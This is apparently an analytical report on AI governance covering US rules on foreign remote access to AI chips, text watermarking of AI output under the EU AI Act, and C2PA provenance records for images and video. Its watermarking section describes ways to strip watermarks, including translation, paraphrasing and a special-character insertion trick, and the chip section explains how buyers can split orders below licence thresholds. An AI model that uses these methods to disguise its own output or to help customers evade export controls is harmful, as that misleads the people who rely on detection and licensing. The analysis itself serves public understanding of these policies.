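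CSET, the Georgetown research centre, took a middle position. It advised Commerce to go ahead with only customer identification for now, to work out the details with providers so that the checks didn't become expensive, and to explain more clearly what the department hoped to achieve by monitoring AI.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. He left in place his own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks, but the proposal seems to have stalled.

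### From the Diffusion Rule to remote access

In its last days, the Biden administration tried a broader approach. Its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, also called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and mainly controlled how many chips each could get. The Trump administration dropped it that May amid protests from companies and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster. The replacement took 18 months, leaving companies unsure which parts of the old guidance still applied.

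Renting remained legal throughout. In 2009 BIS had advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that nothing crosses a border when a foreign customer uses a server remotely and can't download the software. That reasoning made more sense when customers rented servers to run a payroll than it does now that a customer can rent thousands of AI chips and take away a trained model.

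The Remote Access Security Act would extend the export-control statute to remote access. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. Reuters then reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies feared the scandal around Jensen Huang would help the bill pass. One large Chinese cloud company had discussed securing computing capacity abroad, and smaller AI developers were considering doing the same in Southeast Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

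Commerce acted within days of that report. Its rule came out on 16 November and took effect on the 19th. Commerce used its powers under the 2018 export-control law to skip the usual advance comment period, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The rule's authorship was also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS will still have to enforce the rule, with the same few staff who struggle to police smuggling.

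### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule controls chips, which export law already covers, according to what their owner will do with them. An exporter needs a licence for a chip, wherever it is going, if the exporter knows that it will be used in a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. News summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule slightly inaccurately as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export.

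A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of chip power. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16), so about 760 H100s reach the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 of them reach it.

The rule also applies if a data centre's owner decides to supply Chinese companies after importing the chips. For example, a data centre in Norway might import 5,000 H100s for European customers and later lease 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The original exporter would have done nothing wrong, but the data centre would need a licence. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so some leases may still be allowed.

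A second licence requirement covers any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. It applies regardless of who the eventual customer is. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the monthly reports are filed, but they still need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

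The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect ownership, because a customer's own address doesn't determine whether a licence is needed. A chip exporter also has to look past its direct customer, because whether anyone needs a licence depends on the AI developer at the end of the supply chain. For example, Nvidia may sell chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a neocloud, which rents them to a reseller, which serves the developer.

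Even a company's nationality can be disputed. Megaspeed is a large buyer of Nvidia chips, and US officials suspect it of passing chips on. On the day of the announcement, Stan described it as a Singapore company, while Johnson called it Chinese. Its country of registration wouldn't settle the question, because the rule is based on where a company's headquarters and ultimate parent are.

The rule's legal basis is not entirely secure. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the 2009 and 2014 opinions considerably without overturning them. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule. If a court sided with the companies, a statute such as the Remote Access Security Act would matter a great deal.

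### What small and split purchases escape

A Chinese company can still rent up to about 750 H100s from a data centre outside the five listed countries without anyone needing a licence, provided the data centre's other Chinese business doesn't take it over the limit. Leading developers use far more chips, but 750 is enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The same run would take about five months on 750 chips. The reported figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and V3 is now an old model, but Chinese developers built much of their reputation on models of that size.

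A customer could rent still more chips within the limit by splitting its order between data centres. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Ten unconnected data centres, each renting 750 H100s to the same Chinese company, would supply 7,500 chips. The company would struggle to train one large model on them, because connecting the sites closely enough to do so might make them count as linked. It could run finished models quite easily, because each site can handle a share of users' questions separately.

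Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether those sites count as one, and whether to serve Chinese customers separately from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and separating the customers might make the rule easier to enforce, but the advice also shows companies which arrangements keep the total low. To prevent this kind of avoidance, banking law makes it a crime to split a deposit to avoid a report. Enforcing a similar ban on splitting orders for computing power would require someone who can see all the orders, which no single seller can do.

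Recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt at any size. BIS says they don't pose the same threat. The exemption still requires sellers to find out what a customer does with the chips, as well as who owns the customer, because the same chips can be used to rank videos and, later that day, to train a language model.

### What the rule leaves out for safety

Egan and Heim's scheme was partly meant to warn governments about dangerous AI development anywhere, but the November rule focuses almost entirely on China and the other embargoed countries. A French startup or a wealthy cult in Australia could rent 50,000 H100s in a Norwegian data centre, and the seller would only have to confirm that the customer had no parent company in an embargoed country. The seller would not have to ask what the customer was training or tell anyone about it.

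The rule also appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. It applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so an American data centre that bought its chips domestically could probably rent them to a Chinese company without a licence. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer.

| | Who has to check | Customers of concern | Smallest purchase covered | Position in December 2026 |
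|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 proposal** | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | All foreign customers and their owners | Any account | Stalled |
| **November 2026 rule, data centres** | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | Companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country | About 760 H100s per site or linked group | In force, with a deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing services |
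| **November 2026 rule, five countries** | Chip exporters | All buyers except American companies | Any advanced chip | In force |
| **Nvidia's customer lists** | Neoclouds | All customers | Not published | Reported by the press, not announced |

A safety scheme could build on the same paperwork. Once a seller has traced a customer's ownership and asked about its plans, reporting the largest training runs to a regulator would take little extra work. It is harder to say what the regulator would do with the report, and CSET may have had this in mind when it asked Commerce to explain its aims.

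### When it pays not to ask

Because the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, sellers have a reason not to find out. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour, renting out a thousand of Nvidia's B300 chips nonstop for a year brings in about $63 million. Suppose a seller would make $20 million in profit on such a contract and suspects that the customer has a Chinese parent. If the seller asks and the answer is yes, it has to apply for a licence and may lose the contract, but if it doesn't ask, it keeps the profit and can later say that it didn't know.

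Export law has long tried to rule out that defence. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer that awareness when a company ignores facts it knows or deliberately avoids finding out more. BIS guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" and says that a policy of avoiding bad news can lead to a heavier penalty. It also lists red flags that oblige an exporter to ask more questions, such as a buyer who won't say what a product is for. For a neocloud, a two-month-old company with no website that wants 2,000 GPUs would be an obvious red flag.

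This works well against a seller who has seen something suspicious, but poorly against one who has deliberately avoided seeing it. Under the older guidance, an exporter with no red flags could generally accept what a customer said about itself. Under the November rule's due diligence requirement, the seller is expected to investigate ownership even when nothing looks wrong.

This could change the seller's decision in the invented contract. Suppose the seller would lose $100 million if officials caught it and proved that it had deliberately avoided asking who owned the customer. If the chance of that is 5 percent, the expected loss is $5 million, and not asking is still more profitable. But if the seller has to keep a file on every large customer's ownership, an inspector only needs to request the file, and an empty one is strong evidence. If that raises the chance to 40 percent, the expected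 loss is $40 million, and asking is the better choice. This result depends on the files being inspected, and BIS has not yet had time to show how often it will inspect them or what it will accept as "robust".

### Nvidia asks for the customer lists

Nvidia had been tightening its own checks for months before the rule. By July 2026 it had cut its list of approved Asian customers by more than half and toughened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). In early November it was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction from the foreign cloud companies: "It will definitely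 hurt business".

After the rule took effect, sellers of Nvidia's chips began refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any capacity to Chinese companies, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). For a data centre with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's earlier limit would have allowed Chinese companies to rent up to 4,900. The government's rule allows about 760 without a licence, and the sellers' terms allow none. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers in the same way, because refusing them is cheaper than checking each one and safer than risking a mistake.

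By the end of November, Nvidia was also requiring neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it would allocate chips, according to a report from The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the terms. If the report is right, Nvidia now runs something close to a worldwide KYC scheme and can enforce it with a stronger penalty than most regulators have, since a neocloud can't rent out computing power without chips.

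The customer lists have commercial uses too. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, and Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, which has little to do with export controls. Faisal reports that Nvidia has disclosed potential purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion to neoclouds. A neocloud may therefore have to show its customer list to a company that supports its competitors. Nvidia's partners had already objected when it reportedly told cloud companies that they could lease chips only to customers it approved (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*). Unlike Nvidia, a government agency would have to publish its criteria for approving customers and hear appeals.

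The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Faisal. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Neocloud shares have also fallen sharply since 13 November, but Huang had resigned the day before, so the rule can't be the only cause. Almost all of these losses come from sales that sellers give up once they know who the customers are, rather than from the cost of checking, so cheaper checks would not have removed this reason to resist.

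People who want stricter rules also object that the threshold leaves room for useful training runs, that licences are decided case by case, and that a later administration could grant them freely. The rule may also push some demand back into smuggling. SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China, and expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them on rented chips abroad. Stan reports that China has threatened countermeasures.

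Thousands of B300s, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, have gone up for resale, and Asian data centres are looking for American customers instead. The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 percent in a month. These are early signs that the rule is changing who gets the chips. They also mean neoclouds with empty servers will be under more pressure to accept a new customer from Singapore without asking who owns it.

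## Watermarks in AI-written text

A text watermark lets a teacher, an editor or a researcher find out afterwards that a model probably wrote something. This is a more modest aim than that of chip tracking, weight security and customer checks, which are meant to keep AI away from the wrong people. Watermarking also costs far less, since it needs only a small change to the software that picks a model's words. OpenAI reportedly had a watermark ready by about 2023 but didn't announce one for ChatGPT until October 2026, two months after European law began to require it.

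### The green-list method

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues showed how to hide a pattern in these choices. In a simple version of their method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to select a random half of the vocabulary, the "green list", before each choice. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, which makes green tokens more likely but still allows others.

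The method works only where the model has more than one likely next word. Suppose the higher score makes each green token seven times as likely relative to the others. If "grey" and "overcast" fit a sentence equally well and only "grey" is green, the chance of "grey" rises from 50 percent to about 88 percent. But if the model gives "Mathematica" a 99.9 percent chance of being the next word, and that word isn't green, the chance of a green token rises only from 0.1 to 0.7 percent. Essays therefore carry a much stronger watermark than computer code or a list of dates.

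A detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In text written without the key, each token has an even chance of being green, so a passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from 100, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, the excess is 30/√50, or about 4.2 standard deviations, a number called *z*. Chance alone would produce a *z* that high in about 1 passage in 100,000.

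Short passages give much weaker evidence. If 65 percent of the tokens are green, as in that example, but the passage has only 50 tokens, *z* is 2.1, and about 1 unmarked passage in 60 would score at least that high. With 800 tokens, *z* is 8.5, and a false alarm is practically impossible.

Editing also weakens the signal, by more than the proportion of words changed. If someone replaces a random quarter of the 200 tokens, the detector can read only 56 percent of the tokens correctly, because both a token and the one before it must be unchanged. The expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to about 117, and *z* from 4.2 to 2.4. If each green list depended on the four preceding tokens instead of one, only 24 percent of the tokens would still count, and *z* would be about 1, too low to indicate a watermark.

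### Google's version

SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini models since 2024, can watermark text without changing the model's scores. In a simplified version, the software draws two candidate tokens using the model's normal probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1, with equal probability, and the software picks the candidate with the higher number. If the two candidates are different tokens, the chosen one has a 1 three times out of four, instead of half the time, and the detector checks for that surplus. The real system runs several rounds, like a knockout tournament. The key is as likely to favour a token as to count against it, so over many keys each token appears as often as it would without the watermark.

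Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares text watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows pi can check a record of the game and see that the moves match its digits.

Google tried the method on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that Google ran the trial itself and published only aggregate results. Google also used a setting that already guarantees mathematically that a single answer is as good as an unmarked one. The guarantee doesn't cover a series of answers. With one fixed key, repeated answers to the same question become more alike, though developers can reduce this.

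### The tool OpenAI didn't release

SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT, that its staff had argued about it for roughly two years, and that it had been ready for about a year. One person familiar with the project told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the article, which put the tool's effectiveness at 99.9 percent. A detection rate means little unless one also knows how long the passages were, how much people had edited them, and how often the tool flagged human writing.

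OpenAI also surveyed opinion twice in April 2023, according to a Journal report quoted by Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI. In one survey, people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69 percent of ChatGPT users thought such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

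The two results are compatible because they come from different groups. People who read or grade text benefit from knowing where it came from, while many people who use ChatGPT to write would prefer that nobody could tell. The benefit is largely an externality, and OpenAI would have lost customers. The question about a rival also matches the coordination problem almost exactly. Users may exaggerate in a survey, and those who would use ChatGPT less might not leave it. A more revealing question would have been how many would use ChatGPT less if every rival had watermarks too.

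Willison concluded that a watermark on one company's model would be bad for business and also ineffective, because anyone determined to cheat could use another model.

OpenAI replied publicly in a 4 August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), which gave other reasons and didn't mention customers. The update described the watermark as highly accurate and able to withstand local changes such as paraphrasing. But anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. The last method works because the model chooses each word based partly on the special character before it, and once that character is deleted, the detector checks the word against a different preceding token.

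According to the reply, a watermark might also stigmatize AI as a writing aid for people who aren't native English speakers, and even a low error rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written essays would flag 100,000 out of 10 million. OpenAI said it had prioritized marking images and sound, where it thought the risks were higher.

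### The European duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the text, sound, images and video it produces in a machine-readable form, and to make this output detectable as AI-generated. The marking has to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, and companies may take cost and the state of the art into account. A weak watermark may therefore be legal if nobody knows how to make a much better one.

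The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The grace period has just ended, so it is too early to tell how strictly regulators will enforce the duty.

A voluntary code of practice from the European Commission's AI Office adds some detail. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed it by the time the duty began. The code accepts watermarking as one way to mark text and commits signatories to providing a means of detection. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters discussed with the major providers how short a text could be before a watermark harmed its quality, and settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.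 Companies that don't sign the code must still obey Article 50.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would watermark all their text worldwide and that users couldn't turn this off. The company said it didn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December it had added the watermark to many older models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, although six of them may not apply it reliably if a developer changes certain settings for how the model picks words.

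OpenAI limited its October watermark to the EU, except for the option it gave developers who use its programming interface (API). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the watermark would reach ChatGPT and Codex over the following weeks, on both free and paid plans.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **On by default** | Worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU |
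| **Developers using the API** | On, with no way to opt out | Off unless the developer turns it on |
| **Method** | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain, OpenAI's own method |
| **Who can use the detector** | Eligible bodies such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and some business customers | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

Many Claude users were angry. Nemecek and colleagues describe online arguments with thousands of participants and press reports of customers cancelling their subscriptions. More than 10,000 people bookmarked a tool on the software site GitHub that supposedly removed the watermark, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some critics said the watermark was easy to remove and therefore useless, while others said it was impossible to escape.

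Others suspected that the watermark secretly identified users. Anthropic denies this, and the published version of SynthID-Text carries no information about the user. But a company could identify users by giving each customer a different key and checking which key matches a text, and outsiders could not tell. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys.

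The reaction gives OpenAI's 2023 survey some support, since a few users evidently did leave over a watermark. But nobody has published how many left, so the reaction doesn't show that the survey's 30 percent figure was realistic.

### Whether watermarks make the writing worse

*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an article from the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, puts the critics' case well. A model should choose the word that best fits the meaning and tone, but a watermark will sometimes make it choose a less precise word because the algorithm favours it.

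This is a fair criticism of the green-list method, which can pass over a slightly better word because it isn't green. It is much weaker against the SynthID-Text setting that doesn't change the model's probabilities. A user may get "grey" where an unmarked model would have written "overcast", but a different random number could have led to the same substitution. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code, says quality suffers only in very short texts.

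Nemecek and colleagues tested that setting on two smaller models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had each model answer 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark. They also generated a second set of unmarked answers with different random numbers, to measure how much answers vary by chance. The watermark changed the prose no more than the new random numbers did. In a blind comparison of marked and unmarked answers, another AI model rated most pairs as ties and preferred the watermarked answer in about half of the rest.

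The results were less consistent for code. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's programs passed their tests about as often with the watermark as without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent, which is more than chance would explain and might well matter to a programmer. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, and the detector did little better than guessing.

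For prose, the evidence favours the defenders of watermarking, but it relies on small models and an AI judge, while the dispute is about Claude. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It could settle most of the argument by publishing pairs of answers from the same Claude model with and without the watermark, which Nemecek and colleagues think would cost little.

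### How much the detectors catch

OpenAI has published results for its own watermark, with the detector set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of unwatermarked text. The detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17 percent.

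Nemecek and colleagues detected SynthID-Text less reliably, catching 39 percent of 200-token prose passages and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token ones at the same error rate. The two sets of tests used different models, topics and detectors, so the results don't show that OpenAI's method is better. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison in OpenAI's documents.

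Theory gives a reason to expect textGrain to cope poorly with editing. The method limits how much the key can influence each word, so that the same question can still get varied answers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that this limit makes the standard form of the method harder to detect. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, that a fraction *n*<sup>−*p*</sup> of them still carry the watermark after editing, and that the model's uncertainty about each token is roughly *n*<sup>−*q*</sup>. As *n* becomes very large, a detector can find textGrain only if *p* + *q* is less than ½. For Gumbel-max, Aaronson's method, the condition is that *p* + *q*/2 is less than ½, which is easier to meet.

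In a text of 10,000 tokens where the model's uncertainty is about 10 percent, so that *q* is ¼, around 10 percent of the tokens would have to keep the textGrain watermark, compared with about 3 percent for Gumbel-max. These figures are rough because the theorem ignores constant factors. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy scheme that preserves variety and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so a better design may be possible.

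The 1 percent error rate is also less certain than it looks. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, explain that a method can meet this target on average across all possible keys, but a company uses only one. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10 percent of it, the average is 1 percent, but a company with the bad key will make ten times as many false accusations as it promised. They rebuilt textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report and found that its error rate averaged close to 1 percent but was well above that for some keys. For SynthID, they tested a detector that sets its threshold using samples of ordinary text. On Python code, its error rate exceeded the 1 percent target with every key.

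Dao and colleagues recommend requiring stronger evidence before flagging a text. Under their approach, a detector can meet a 1 percent target by lowering its threshold from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40,000. In the green-list example, the detector would then need about 129 green tokens out of 200 instead of about 117. They found that this correction reduces detection only slightly for most watermarks, but it doesn't work for a detector like SynthID's that relies on sample texts.

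False alarms become more likely when each company has its own detector. A teacher who checks a human-written essay with five detectors, each with an independent 1 percent false alarm rate, has nearly a 5 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Was OpenAI right to wait?

The new figures support OpenAI's concern about evasion. A student who rewrites one word in four will usually avoid detection, and one who runs the essay through a model without a watermark almost certainly will. The figures also support its concern about false accusations, since Dao and colleagues found that some keys flag well over 1 percent of human writing. Only researchers and organisations that OpenAI approves can run its detector to check whether the key it uses has this problem.

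But many people don't bother to rewrite. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and a model wrote 100 of them. Half of the students who used a model hand in the text unchanged, and the others alter a quarter of the words. If OpenAI's detection rates of 95 percent for unchanged text and 17 percent for altered text apply, the detector catches about 56 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 honest students. About one in seven flagged students is innocent. That is far too many to punish students based on the detector alone, but the result would be very useful to a researcher studying how common AI writing is at the university.

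Watermark detectors can harm non-native English speakers even when they are accurate. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that even proofreading by Claude can trigger a detection. A detection therefore doesn't show whose ideas the text contains. The best-known evidence that AI detectors are unfair to non-native speakers concerns a different kind of tool, which looks for predictable wording. A watermark detector looks for a key, so a limited vocabulary shouldn't trigger it in the same way.

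The 2026 results are less useful for judging the tool that OpenAI held back in 2023. OpenAI said in 2024 that the earlier watermark survived paraphrasing, whereas textGrain loses most of its detectability when a quarter of the words change. The company may have given up some robustness for more varied answers, or it may have tested the earlier tool less harshly. In either case, OpenAI could have let researchers test the earlier tool under the restrictions it now places on textGrain's detector, and none of its 2024 objections ruled that out.

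### What the order of events suggests

OpenAI held back its watermark while users could move to an unmarked rival, then introduced one after Article 50 bound every company selling in the EU. This fits a coordination failure that a law solved, but the fines alone could also explain why OpenAI acted. The technology didn't have to become more efficient first, since Anthropic says its watermark barely affects speed and uses no extra tokens. OpenAI endorsed the European code in June 2026, but the legal duty was then less than two months away, so the endorsement is weak evidence that it had wanted a common rule.

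OpenAI's conduct outside Europe is better evidence. By October 2026 Google and Anthropic were already watermarking text there, so a ChatGPT user who disliked watermarks could no longer avoid them by switching to Gemini or a new Claude model. If OpenAI had mainly feared losing users to those two companies, it could have made its watermark a global default at fairly low risk. It chose a regional start instead, saying this would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". It may still have worried about other rivals, or doubted that the watermark was worth the trouble.

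Some of those rivals will stay outside any agreement. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the tokens, and can leave the watermark out. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, has released a tool said to strip the watermark from Claude's text. A law can require all the large companies to adopt watermarks at the same time, but writers could still use other models.

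Google's record is also evidence against the idea that no company could go first. Google watermarked Gemini's text for about two years before the law required it, and its trial found no drop in ratings. However, the raters presumably didn't know which answers were watermarked, while OpenAI's survey asked about a watermark that users would know about. The anger at Anthropic likewise followed a public announcement.

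Anthropic adopted its worldwide watermark to comply with a European law and couldn't easily confine it to Europe, so the watermark is weaker evidence than it seems that the company changed its mind about watermarking. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, so it might apply the watermark less widely once it can. Most teachers and readers can't yet check a text themselves because both companies restrict access to their detectors. This protects people from careless accusations and makes the watermark easier for users to accept, but it also withholds most of the benefit from the public, which favoured a detection tool by four to one.

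## Provenance records for images and video

Image and video files can carry a signed record of where they came from, unlike text pasted into an email. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the records are called Content Credentials. Six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the coalition now has hundreds of members, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Several of these companies run AI generators that don't always add the records, or social platforms that lose them.

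### How a Content Credential works

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, OpenAI's software writes a few statements about the file, such as which program made it and that the program used generative AI. C2PA calls these statements assertions. For a photograph, they might cover the camera, lens, time and place.

The software then uses the image data to compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel does. It bundles the hash with the assertions and signs the bundle with a secret key. If a forger moves the record to another picture, the hash won't match, and if they rewrite the assertions, the signature will no longer be valid.

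A signature proves little if nobody knows whose key made it, since anyone can create a key. A certificate authority therefore vouches that the key belongs to OpenAI, and the software that reads the record has a list of trusted authorities. If the signature is valid and the authority is on the list, a website can show the viewer a label.

None of these steps tests whether AI made the picture or whether the street flooded. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* compares the record to the ownership papers of an oil painting. Those papers help a buyer only if they were written honestly and kept.

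### From the generator to the feed

An image or video can lose its provenance record before anyone sees it, or the generator might never have written one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that all videos from Sora, its video app, carried Content Credentials, but The Washington Post found that the version for software developers didn't add them.

The person who made the picture may then crop it in an editing app. An app that supports C2PA adds a new signed entry for the crop and links it to OpenAI's original. Other apps may save a new file with no record, or keep the old record with a hash that no longer matches the image. A screenshot also produces a new file with no record.

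Next, when someone uploads a picture, the platform usually shrinks and recompresses it to save storage, which changes the image data and often discards the record. A platform can read the record first and store the contents, but its engineers have to build that step. Finally, the platform has to display a label in the feed. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

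Small losses at each step compound. Suppose the generator, the editor, the upload system and the feed each keep the provenance record 80 percent of the time. A viewer would then see a label only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). For 90 percent of AI images to reach viewers with a label, each step would have to keep the record more than 97 percent of the time.

### Watermarks in the pixels

An invisible watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive when the provenance record is gone. In a simple version, a secret key assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of a million pixels, and the software adds that number to the pixel's brightness. On a scale from 0 to 255, the change is too small to see. To find the watermark, a detector subtracts the average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the key's number for that pixel, and adds up the results.

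In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative results nearly cancel. If a typical pixel is 50 steps from the average, the total over a million pixels usually differs from zero by about 50 × √1,000,000, or 50,000. In a marked picture, every pixel adds an extra 1, so the total is about a million, or 20 standard deviations above zero. Even a crop with a quarter of the pixels would score about 10 standard deviations above zero, provided its position in the original picture was known.

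Resizing or rotating the picture defeats this simple version, because the pixels no longer line up with the key. Google's SynthID, which marks images and videos that Google's AI tools make, uses neural networks trained to add and detect a pattern that survives more kinds of editing. A watermark holds much less information than a Content Credential. It can show that a certain company's model made or changed a picture, but it doesn't list the edits.

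Only someone with the right detector can read a watermark. In October 2025 OpenAI kept the detector for Sora's watermark to itself. OpenAI now has a page where anyone can check an image or sound file, but not yet a video, for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. OpenAI's use of a competitor's watermark is a good sign, since a teacher or journalist can't be expected to try a different detector for every company.

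Watermarks can also end up on real pictures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, describes how someone can feed a genuine photo to an AI system and get it back unchanged except for an added watermark. A politician could use this to dismiss an embarrassing photo as a fake.

In October 2026 the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The posters may have been mistaken, since phones and editing apps now retouch photos with AI almost without users noticing. But readers can't tell from the label "made or edited" whether AI removed a lamp post or invented a crowd.

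### What the tests found

The Post's reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube showed a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", which was in a description that viewers had to click to open. TikTok and LinkedIn had both announced in 2024 that they would use the standard to label AI video, but neither labelled this one. Because the reporters tested only one clip, their results can't show how often a platform fails.

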